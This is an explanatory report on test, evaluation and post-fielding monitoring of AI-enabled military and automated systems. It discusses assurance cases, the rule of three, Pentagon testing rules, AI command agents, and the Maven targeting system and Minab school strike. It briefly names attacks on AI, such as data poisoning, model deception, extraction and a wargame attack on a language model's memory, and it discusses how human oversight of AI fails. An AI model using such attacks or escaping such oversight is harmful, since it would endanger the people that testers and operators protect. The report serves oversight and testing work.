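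The Department of Defense's companion manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds attacks on AI, including poisoning a model's data, deceiving the model and extracting information from it. Under the manual, testers should consider the data, the model and the sensors. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but the manual lists this under human-machine integration, separately from the attacks. It does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The agent in the wargame seems to have used a language model, since one of Red's attacks was on a language model's memory, so the manual would not cover that part of the swarm.

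In February 2026, the Department of War followed with rules for earlier testing. Its *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) requires risk assessments that include wargaming with operators, designers, and people who represent cyber attackers and defenders. The Software Engineering Institute did something similar, but without operators. A change to the concept of operations is also a reason to reassess the risks, even if the software stays the same. Testers may not drop a test because they know a component will fail it.

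The Department of War is less demanding about the tests themselves, which use representative operators only "as applicable or practicable". Its examples of AI weaknesses concern poisoned data, altered analytics and stolen models. But one of its listed test types examines how people might use a system in unplanned or unexpected ways, and a red team could use that type of test to attack procedures.

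The written rules cover operators and procedures, most clearly in the 2024 manual on survivability, but it is less clear who would try an attack like the diversion in the wargame. In that diversion, nobody breaks into a computer or corrupts a model, and the drone correctly reports seeing something ambiguous. The manual's wording is broad enough to cover such an attack, but it specifies a cyber red team. A programme could therefore complete all its cyber and AI tests without anyone trying to lure a drone off its route, unless the test plan assigns someone to attack the concept of operations.

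## Judging the evidence and deciding whether to field

After the trials, exercises and red-team attacks, someone has to decide whether to field the system. Richard and colleagues distinguish this decision from test and evaluation because it depends on operational need, cost and schedule as well as the testers' judgement. The person deciding is usually outside the test organisation and probably did not watch the trials, so they need a written account of what the trials showed.

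### Claim, evidence and argument

An assurance case is an account of this kind. Its *claims* are statements of what must hold for the system to be acceptable, its *evidence* is what people have observed of the system, and its *argument* is the reasoning from evidence gathered under test conditions to claims about the system in service. Richard and colleagues worry most about cases with clear claims and plenty of evidence but a weak argument, because such cases look complete.

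A short case for the harbour patrol boat's operators might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 31 alerts an hour, port staff who have passed the course check at least 90% of pictures within 30 seconds |
| Evidence | A year of radar logs contains no hour with more than 31 alerts |
| Evidence | At 31 alerts an hour, ten test operators took 18 seconds a picture on average and checked 94% in time |
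| Argument, step 1 | Next year's traffic will resemble last year's |
| Argument, step 2 | The pictures in the trial resemble those in service, because they came from the harbour's own cameras by day and night |
| Argument, step 3 | Port staff will be as quick as the test operators |

The third step is the weak one. The test operators were volunteers who had finished the course a week earlier and worked two-hour sessions. Port staff will work eight-hour shifts, and some will have taken the course a year earlier. If they need 22 seconds a picture instead of 18, the queueing formula used earlier gives about 87% checked in time, and the claim is false. More trials with the same volunteers would make the 94% estimate more precise but would not measure how port staff perform.

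The designers could repair the case by repeating the trial with port staff at the end of a shift. If they have no time for that, they could weaken the claim. At 24 alerts an hour, an operator who takes 22 seconds per alert still checks 90% of them in time, so the harbour could start with that limit.

A reviewer can look for weak steps by asking how the test differed from service. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence comes from a particular version of the system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures, each of which may not match service. In the harbour case, the reviewer should also question the measure, because "checked in time" doesn't mean "judged correctly". An operator could meet the claim by glancing at every picture and clearing every vessel.

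People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they can end up looking mainly for evidence that supports approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case's writers had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, partly because everyone assumed that a type with 30 years of service must be safe. An independent reviewer with time to look for flaws in the argument provides some protection against this.

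### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a team completes 300 independent trials of a task without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Testers conventionally reject a failure rate if the chance of a result like the one observed would be under 5%, so they can rule out rates of 1% or more, but not a rate of 0.9%.

The general form is the *rule of three*. After n independent trials with no failures, the failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3.

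A rate of 1% may sound low, but at 31 alerts an hour it means a failure roughly every three and a quarter hours. Ruling out lower rates soon takes a very long time:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on watch at 31 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 30 | 1 hour |
| More than 1% | 300 | 10 hours |
| More than 0.1% | 3,000 | 97 hours |
| More than one in a million | 3 million | 11 years |

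A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 trials. A programme manager may then argue that the failed trial was unrepresentative, for example because the operator had a cold, so testers should agree beforehand on what counts as a valid trial. If the designers change the software or the procedure to fix the cause of the failure, the earlier trials were of a slightly different team, and strictly the count starts again.

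### Why repeated trials with the same crews are not independent

The rule of three assumes that the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. This is rarely true of people, because a crew that misunderstands a procedure on Monday will probably still misunderstand it on Tuesday.

Suppose one crew in ten has wrongly learned that a vessel in distress needs the harbour master's permission to pass, and fails every time it meets one. Testers run 300 trials with ten crews, 30 trials each. There is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten crews has the misconception, in which case the testers would see no failures and report a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate across all crews is 10%. If they instead ran the 300 trials with 30 crews, ten trials each, the chance of missing the problem would fall to about 4%.

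Most dependence is milder than this. Statisticians describe it with a correlation r between trials by the same crew, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (every trial by a crew has the same result). If each crew does m trials, n trials are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With r at 0.2, the 300 trials by ten crews are worth only 44, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7% instead of 1%. Thirty crews doing ten trials each would be worth 107, which gives about 3%. These are approximations, but they show why a tester with a fixed budget should usually recruit more crews and give each one fewer trials.

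Testers also can't estimate r from a clean run, because every crew has the same perfect score. They have to take r from earlier trials or assume a value, and they should state which they did.

Results from different crews may also be dependent, because the crews may all have had the same instructor, worked in the same calm week, or compared notes. Repeated trials of a machine can be even more dependent than repeated trials of people. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, showing it one picture 300 times counts as a single trial of the program.

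### What the Pentagon's rules demand

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covers much of what an assurance case for a human-machine team would need. Testers must evaluate whether users can catch unexpected behaviour and how well they can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform well. They must also evaluate whether the instructions given to users are adequate. The test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming.

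The manual nearly requires an argument as well. Testers must define the full range of operating conditions, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for how the system will perform across that range. But its examples of how to judge whether testing was adequate concern data, such as how far the test pictures differ from those used in training. None concerns the number of crews or how closely they resemble the eventual users, so a programme could satisfy these examples by testing with ten volunteers.

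The manual's largest gap is its scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included changes to other documents up to July 2026 but none to this one.

#### Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires realistic developmental and operational testing, together with established training, doctrine and tactics. These must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated against adversaries who adapt, and that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or requests operator input. The directive sets no numerical threshold for sufficient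 confidence. It also requires the operator's display to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. That requirement would have been hard to meet with Patriot's launchers in 2003, because readying them in automatic mode could also fire them.

Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. Some categories are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects as targets and not people. Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit this description. It would probably be exempt from the senior review, which is the directive's strongest safeguard, but the ordinary rules on testing and approval would still apply.

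A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The list omits the crew, so a service could halve the number of operators or shorten their training without triggering a new senior review, even though either change might undermine the argument for the original approval. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the harbour patrol boat.

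The 2023 text may no longer be current. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year afterwards. The deadline fell on 3 September. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check for a newer version in *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of directives.

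Congress may write some of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026. The bill would make the senior review a legal obligation and specify criteria for testing. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and give operators adequate information for monitoring. How much these rules help would depend largely on whether testers also check that operators have time to use the controls.

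### Approving automated vehicles

Civil regulators face the same decision with cars, and they differ over who should make it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal regulator acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls like those involving Waymo. States add their own permits, and California has separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use.

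The European Union requires approval before fully automated vehicles go into use. Under its 2022 regulation, an authority examines the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual that covers the tasks of any remote staff. The regulation suggests a target of no more than one death in ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing from driving alone that a vehicle meets this target would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so approval has to rest on an argument combining simulation, tests and audits.

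Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, covers the human role in more detail. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they have to intervene. Some vehicles may still require the person inside to take over, but they must give a warning that the person can perceive, allow enough time to respond, and deal safely with a failure to respond. Uber's arrangement in Tempe could not have qualified under this definition because it depended on a person's constant attention.

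Under the European and British systems, vehicles are independently assessed before they are used around the public. The weakness is that an authority can approve a vehicle only for conditions it has thought of, and a driving test or audit might not have revealed what happened when hundreds of cars met dark traffic lights at the same time. The American system gets vehicles into use sooner and provides evidence from more of them, but other road users bear part of the risk while problems are being discovered.

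### AI agents in military command

In June 2026, the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. If these agents use language models, as most AI agents do, Manual 5000.101 does not cover them.

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They found that the 240 test practices in their review rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, all of which AI agents weaken.

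| Assumption | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can set bounds on what the system might do | It pursues goals without step-by-step instructions |
| Testers can specify its inputs | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Its connections to other systems are fixed | It selects tools, and people may add further agents after approval |
| Its behaviour is repeatable | Each output becomes the input to the next step, so small variations can spread |
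| Test evidence stays current | Its memory changes between one week and the next |
| Its objectives are stable | They may shift under operational pressure |
| Good parts make a good whole | Several agents can each give a valid answer that conflicts with the others |
| A person can supervise it | It acts faster, delegates work and is hard to understand |

Repeatability falls as a task gains steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 independent steps correctly in 0.99^20, or about 82%, of runs. A real agent's steps are not independent, since an early mistake can affect every later one, so a high score on single answers predicts little about performance on the whole task.

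Broad claims such as "the agent plans patrols safely" therefore lack support in the documented methods. Richard and colleagues conclude that four narrower kinds of claim can survive, provided that the methods for supporting them mature. Applied to an agent that plans the harbour's patrols, they might be:

- **A bounded mission.** The agent plans for this harbour, by day, with no more than six boats.
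- **Correctness of the whole path.** Testers check the sources and steps behind a plan as well as the plan itself, because an agent can reach a good plan from last week's tide table by luck.
- **Constraints that a computer enforces.** A separate program rejects any plan that would send a boat into the ferry lane.
- **Known variation.** Given the same task 50 times, the agent leaves a stretch unwatched for more than ten minutes in no more than two runs.

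These claims are more modest than the promises made in public, but a harbour authority could still make good use of them. Richard and colleagues want someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and want the evidence to expire under conditions set in advance. Officials would then keep renewing the decision to field as evidence from service comes in.

All four claims concern the agents. Human supervision is among the weakened assumptions, but Richard and colleagues do not assess methods for testing it. They add that experiments with operators would require stabilising the agent's behaviour first, since nobody can tell whether an operator relies on an agent too much or too little without knowing how well it performs. This omission matters for the decision to field because military promises about AI agents often depend on the person in charge. An official who reads "a human approves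 every plan" in an assurance case should ask for a trial in which people had to catch bad plans.

The paper reviews documented methods, so armed forces may have better secret ones. It also reports no tests of actual agents, and some agents could be more stable than the general analysis implies.

### Fielding early or testing first

American policy currently favours speed. NSPM-11 aims at "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that US Senator Ruben Gallego quotes critically in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The milestones listed in *Internal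 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) concern its commander, careers in robotics and talks with Congress, and none mentions testing.

There is a serious case for fielding early, because delay also causes losses, though nobody investigates them as accidents. Suppose a base faces four drone attacks a month. Its defences now stop half of them, and a new system would stop 80%. During six more months of testing, an average of 7.2 attacks would get through that the new system would have stopped. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that the system has a fault that would make it shoot down one friendly aircraft in those months, and that testing would find the fault. Fielding at once would then lose an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft. On these figures, the commander should wait only if losing an aircraft is more than 36 times as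 bad as a successful drone attack.

Use in service also reveals things that tests cannot. Real crews improvise, opponents adapt, and a test finished two years ago may cover a threat that no longer exists. Richard and colleagues accept that some evidence about AI agents can come only from service.

One argument for independent testing before fielding is that it supplies figures like the 80% and the one in five in that example. Without it, the commander has to use estimates from the developer, who wants to sell the system. Learning in use also works only if somebody notices the failures. An operator who wrongly clears an intruder may never find out, so 300 alerts without a complaint can't be counted as 300 successful trials. Sometimes people learn from failures too late, as with the Patriot losses, although operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified what it tracked.

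Gallego also argues that if a friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to restrict American access to its bases or airspace, an adversary has a reason to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked Hegseth what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how a revised directive might increase the risks.

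#### Who is left to do the testing?

The Pentagon has fewer independent testers than it had. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and reports on the results, while the armed services' own agencies run most of the tests. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support. He said that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Opponents feared that an office that small could not oversee all the programmes on its list.

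A further cut may follow. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds, while the Senate's draft bill would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of director, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office continued to provide timely, rigorous and independent evaluations. That may well be true of the evaluations it completed, but it leaves open how many arguments nobody had time to examine.

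The office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found only three of the office's ten authorised posts filled in February 2026. Of 64 planned efforts, 29 were incomplete in April. The working council meant to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said staff were busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing and give the council a formal charter. The office sets policy and does not test weapons, so its vacancies are not direct evidence of poor testing, but they do slow work on the missing procedures for generative AI.

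Cutting testers doesn't necessarily speed up fielding either. If programmes still need approved test plans and fewer people can review them, approval will take longer. Testing earlier looks more promising. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing human-machine teaming and users' trust during development, when the results can still shape the design and the plan for using the system, to avoid costly rework.

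Speed and testing also conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a system's possible failures don't all need the same treatment. It seems reasonable to require independent tests for any failure that could kill someone before an operator notices it, and to leave slower, reversible problems to be found during closely monitored use. The harbour could let its boats patrol at once with the blocking rule switched off, then turn the rule on after port staff have passed the trial that the volunteers passed.

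## Monitoring the team after fielding

Suppose the port staff pass that trial and the harbour turns on the blocking rule. The result applies to the team as it was that week. Over the next two years, the software may stay the same while much of the work around it changes.

### How the team changes

If the boats do well, the harbour authority may expand their mission to include guarding a cruise terminal, where many more small craft pass close by and alerts come more often. An operator who takes 22 seconds per picture checks 90% of them in time at 24 alerts an hour, but only 84% at 36.

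Staff also leave. If 30% of operators leave each year, only about half of those who passed the trial remain after two years (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). Their replacements may have learned the job from colleagues, including the shortcuts those colleagues take.

Many shortcuts start as reasonable responses to pressure. An operator who can't keep up with 36 alerts an hour may start clearing vessels after 12 seconds instead of 22. The share checked in time then rises from 84% to over 99%, so a manager who watches only that figure will see an improvement while the checks get worse. Growing trust has a similar effect, because months of correct recommendations give operators little reason to look closely.

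### What to record

Each of these changes leaves traces, if somebody has arranged to collect them.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected recommendations, with the reason | Which outputs operators distrust, and whether they are right to | If entering a reason is slow, operators may approve instead |
| Time spent on each decision | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the screen | An open picture doesn't prove that anyone is looking at it |
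| Near misses, such as a boat that starts to block a ferry before the operator calls it off | Weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone | People report fewer if they expect blame |
| Breaches of the operating conditions | Use beyond what the testers covered | Nobody can record a breach of a limit that nobody measures |
| Warnings that operators dismissed | Alarms that are useless, or useful ones that people ignore | The two look the same until somebody investigates |
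| Age of the information behind each decision | Decisions that rest on old data | A new date may mean only that somebody reopened the file |

Averages are a poor guide to decision times, because the average can be 15 seconds even when a tenth of approvals took less than two. Someone also needs the time to read the records and the authority to act on them. Uber, for example, had video of its test drivers, but managers rarely watched it.

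### What a high approval rate shows

Suppose 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong and operators reject 0.2% of all recommendations. Of 10,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong and the operators reject 20. Even if all 20 rejections are justified, the operators catch a tenth of the errors. If half the rejections are mistaken, the operators catch a twentieth. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the rejection rate divided by the error rate.

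The approval rate in this example is 99.8%, which might look like evidence of an excellent system. However, very different teams can produce the same figure:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Wrong | Rejected | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable system, careful operators | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Less reliable system, every rejection justified | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Less reliable system, rejections at random | 200 | 20 | 0 or 1 | About 200 |

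To tell these teams apart, somebody has to find out how many approved recommendations were wrong. Independent reviewers could recheck 250 approvals chosen at random. In the second case, about 1.8% of approvals are wrong, so the reviewers would find four or five errors on average, with about a 1% chance of finding none. The reviewers need information that the operators didn't have, because if they consult the same out-of-date database, they will approve the same errors again.

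A change in how often operators reject the software's recommendations is ambiguous. Fewer rejections may mean that the software has improved or that operators have stopped checking, and a small change may be chance. If operators normally reject about 20 recommendations a month, a month with 15 means little, but a month with 8 is worth investigating.

### When to test again

The harbour authority should decide before fielding which changes will require a new test, because afterwards it will be tempting to dismiss each change as minor. The limits below are invented.

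| Change | New test |
|---|---|
| The boats get a new area or mission | Repeat the hazard analysis, then the operator trial in that area |
| Alerts exceed 24 an hour on any day | Repeat the trial at the higher rate |
| A quarter of the operators have never taken the trial | Test the newcomers |
| The typical checking time falls by a quarter | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many operators catch |
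| The port cuts a supporting post, such as the night supervisor | Rehearse the fallback procedures without that person |
| Engineers change the software, a camera or a data source | Repeat the trials that the change could affect |

Small changes can add up without reaching any of these limits, so the authority also needs tests at fixed dates. Evidence about AI agents that change as they work should have an expiry date in any case.

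The Department of Defense recommends *post-acceptance testing* in its 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems. It gives two reasons. Complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and many of the failures with the worst consequences are very rare. The method has four parts:

- Continuous monitoring through logs, automatic data transmission and feedback from users.
- Regular tests in realistic scenarios, including unusual and difficult ones.
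- Red teams that try to exploit the fielded system or make it fail.
- Analysis of the resulting data to find faults and correct them.

The Department expects the results to improve training and doctrine as well as the machine. It also advises writing down the acceptable range of an AI model's behaviour before deployment. The people who monitor the model can then compare the records with that range.

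The costs of monitoring include staff, equipment and data analysis for as long as the system is in use. Tests can disrupt normal work, and collecting data from a fielded system raises security and privacy questions. Recording how long each operator takes could also do harm, because operators will have a reason to hurry if managers rank them by speed.

Suppose testers plant a wrong recommendation in one of every 200 harbour alerts. At 24 alerts an hour, day and night, they would plant about three a day, which would take up between six and seven hours of operators' time a year. After five weeks, they would have 100 planted errors, enough to estimate the share that operators catch to within about ten percentage points. Doing this safely is a bigger problem than the time it takes. The boats must never act on a planted recommendation, and a real intruder may go unchecked while the operator studies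 a fake one. Planting false targets in a live strike system would be much too dangerous, so armed forces would have to use exercises or a copy of the system.

The guidebook does not cover organisational roles, so each programme must decide who reads the records and who may suspend the system. It also excludes decision aids that do not physically act, though people can change how they use them just as easily.

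### Maven in the Iran war

One such decision aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list targets by type and rank them, find the unit best placed to strike, and generate a plan of attack. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

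Maven began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. By 2026, it was helping to plan a campaign across a whole country, and the people who reviewed its output had a very different job. Its makers had also changed the software greatly, so this is not a pure example of a team changing while its software stays the same.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners had prepared target lists in advance. A better calculation starts from the work required. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A concept of operations for such a campaign should specify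 who will do that work and when.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. If he is right, the plan rested on the assumption that more strikes would bring success, which no test of Maven's accuracy could have checked.

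The organisation around the software also shrank. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce harm to civilians, with specialist staff and a shared data system. DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, after officials proposed major changes in February 2025, parts of the Pentagon stopped funding the data system and lost or reassigned many of these specialists. The committee overseeing the plan stopped meeting. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the team went from ten people to one, an official told The Intercept (2026). A Pentagon spokesman replied in Stars and Stripes (2026) that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm. Losing nine of ten specialists should trigger a new test, even though the inspector general made no finding about any particular strike.

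### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Amnesty International USA counts 156 dead, 120 of them children, which matches the local prosecutor's final count. Iranian state media had reported higher figures.

#### What is established

The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, striking that base the same day, and pictures of missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US forces were probably responsible. The evidence about who fired is strong, although the Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had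 not directly accepted blame. The public evidence does not establish whether Maven, or any other AI, recommended the building as a target.

#### What officials have told reporters

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from unnamed officials. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

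The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

The other account concerns warnings that commanders could see. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the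 platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would have gotten the analyst's note to the people who needed it, but would not have stopped a commander who was already ignoring alerts.

Officials have also given differing accounts of AI's part. Klare notes that in March they told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and described the strike as human error. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. Crust News is a small partisan outlet, and its account is second-hand. The two explanations are compatible, because trusting a machine's output too readily is a human error. GZERO Media cautions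 that people now tend to blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it.

#### Whether the software was at fault

None of these accounts describes a malfunction in Maven, but too little of the evidence is public to rule one out. Even if the software worked as intended, people may have used it in a way that let old information through.

#### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon had not released the investigation's findings by 26 November. Cohen reports that the investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted findings in April. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress that the investigation would finish soon. By October, according to the Bloomberg report, Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November elections.

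The inspector general's report on civilian-harm staff and a quarterly report on the war, the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), are both public. The quarterly report covers costs, American losses and diplomacy up to the end of June, but has no chapter on civilian harm.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, and it called the school clearly identifiable. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

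### Checks on data age, tempo and review

Some checks would have been worth making before the war, whichever account of Minab turns out to be right. The limits here are again invented.

| Question | Test | The concept fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target information current? | Compare every target with recent imagery and public maps | Anyone can approve a target before somebody has resolved a mismatch |
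| Do doubts reach the decision-maker? | Have an analyst record a doubt in the usual tool | The person approving the target cannot see it the next day |
| Do warnings stop anyone? | Include expired entries in an exercise | A commander approves one without a new check |
| Can reviewers keep up? | Run the list at the wartime rate with planted errors, then at half that rate | Reviewers catch clearly fewer errors at the wartime rate |
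| Is the second review independent? | Give the second reviewer other sources and hide the first verdict | The second reviewer repeats errors that the other sources would have exposed |

The first test covers every target because a sample might miss a serious mistake. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If 0.1% of them were really civilian buildings, that would be 13 buildings, and a random sample of 200 targets would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. A sample can be used to estimate a list's error rate, but finding the individual mistakes requires a full comparison. Some targeting experts suggest comparing targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and having a person review each anomaly. This would produce false alarms, and an adversary could exploit it by labelling a base as a school on a public map, so a person would still need to make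 the final judgement.

A limit on data age would not be enough. The imagery was reportedly seven years old, but a wall had separated the school from the base about a decade before the strike. If both reports are correct, the imagery was taken after the wall went up, and somebody still had to look at it and ask whether the building was still military, as the analyst apparently did in 2019. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures exist for reporting such concerns and for reviewing a target after somebody raises one. A tester could answer both questions by recording a doubt about a target and tracking the response.

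The planned tempo also needs testing with human reviewers, because extra time helps only if they use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might let an operator stop an obviously wrong engagement, but it is far too short to establish what a building is used for. The proposal also doesn't address target lists that people prepare in advance.

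Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified on 16 September 2026 at a hearing on military AI held by the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). She also said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. An exercise with planted errors could measure all three. Her testimony was about a general risk and is not evidence about Minab.

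Monitoring also has to get lessons to people still doing the work. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still ordering strikes. The usual detailed review of intelligence after a notable strike had not begun by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Those reasons may justify a late final report, but they don't justify withholding an interim warning about old target data. The NTSB issued its 737 MAX recommendations in September 2019, before investigators had published a final report on either crash.
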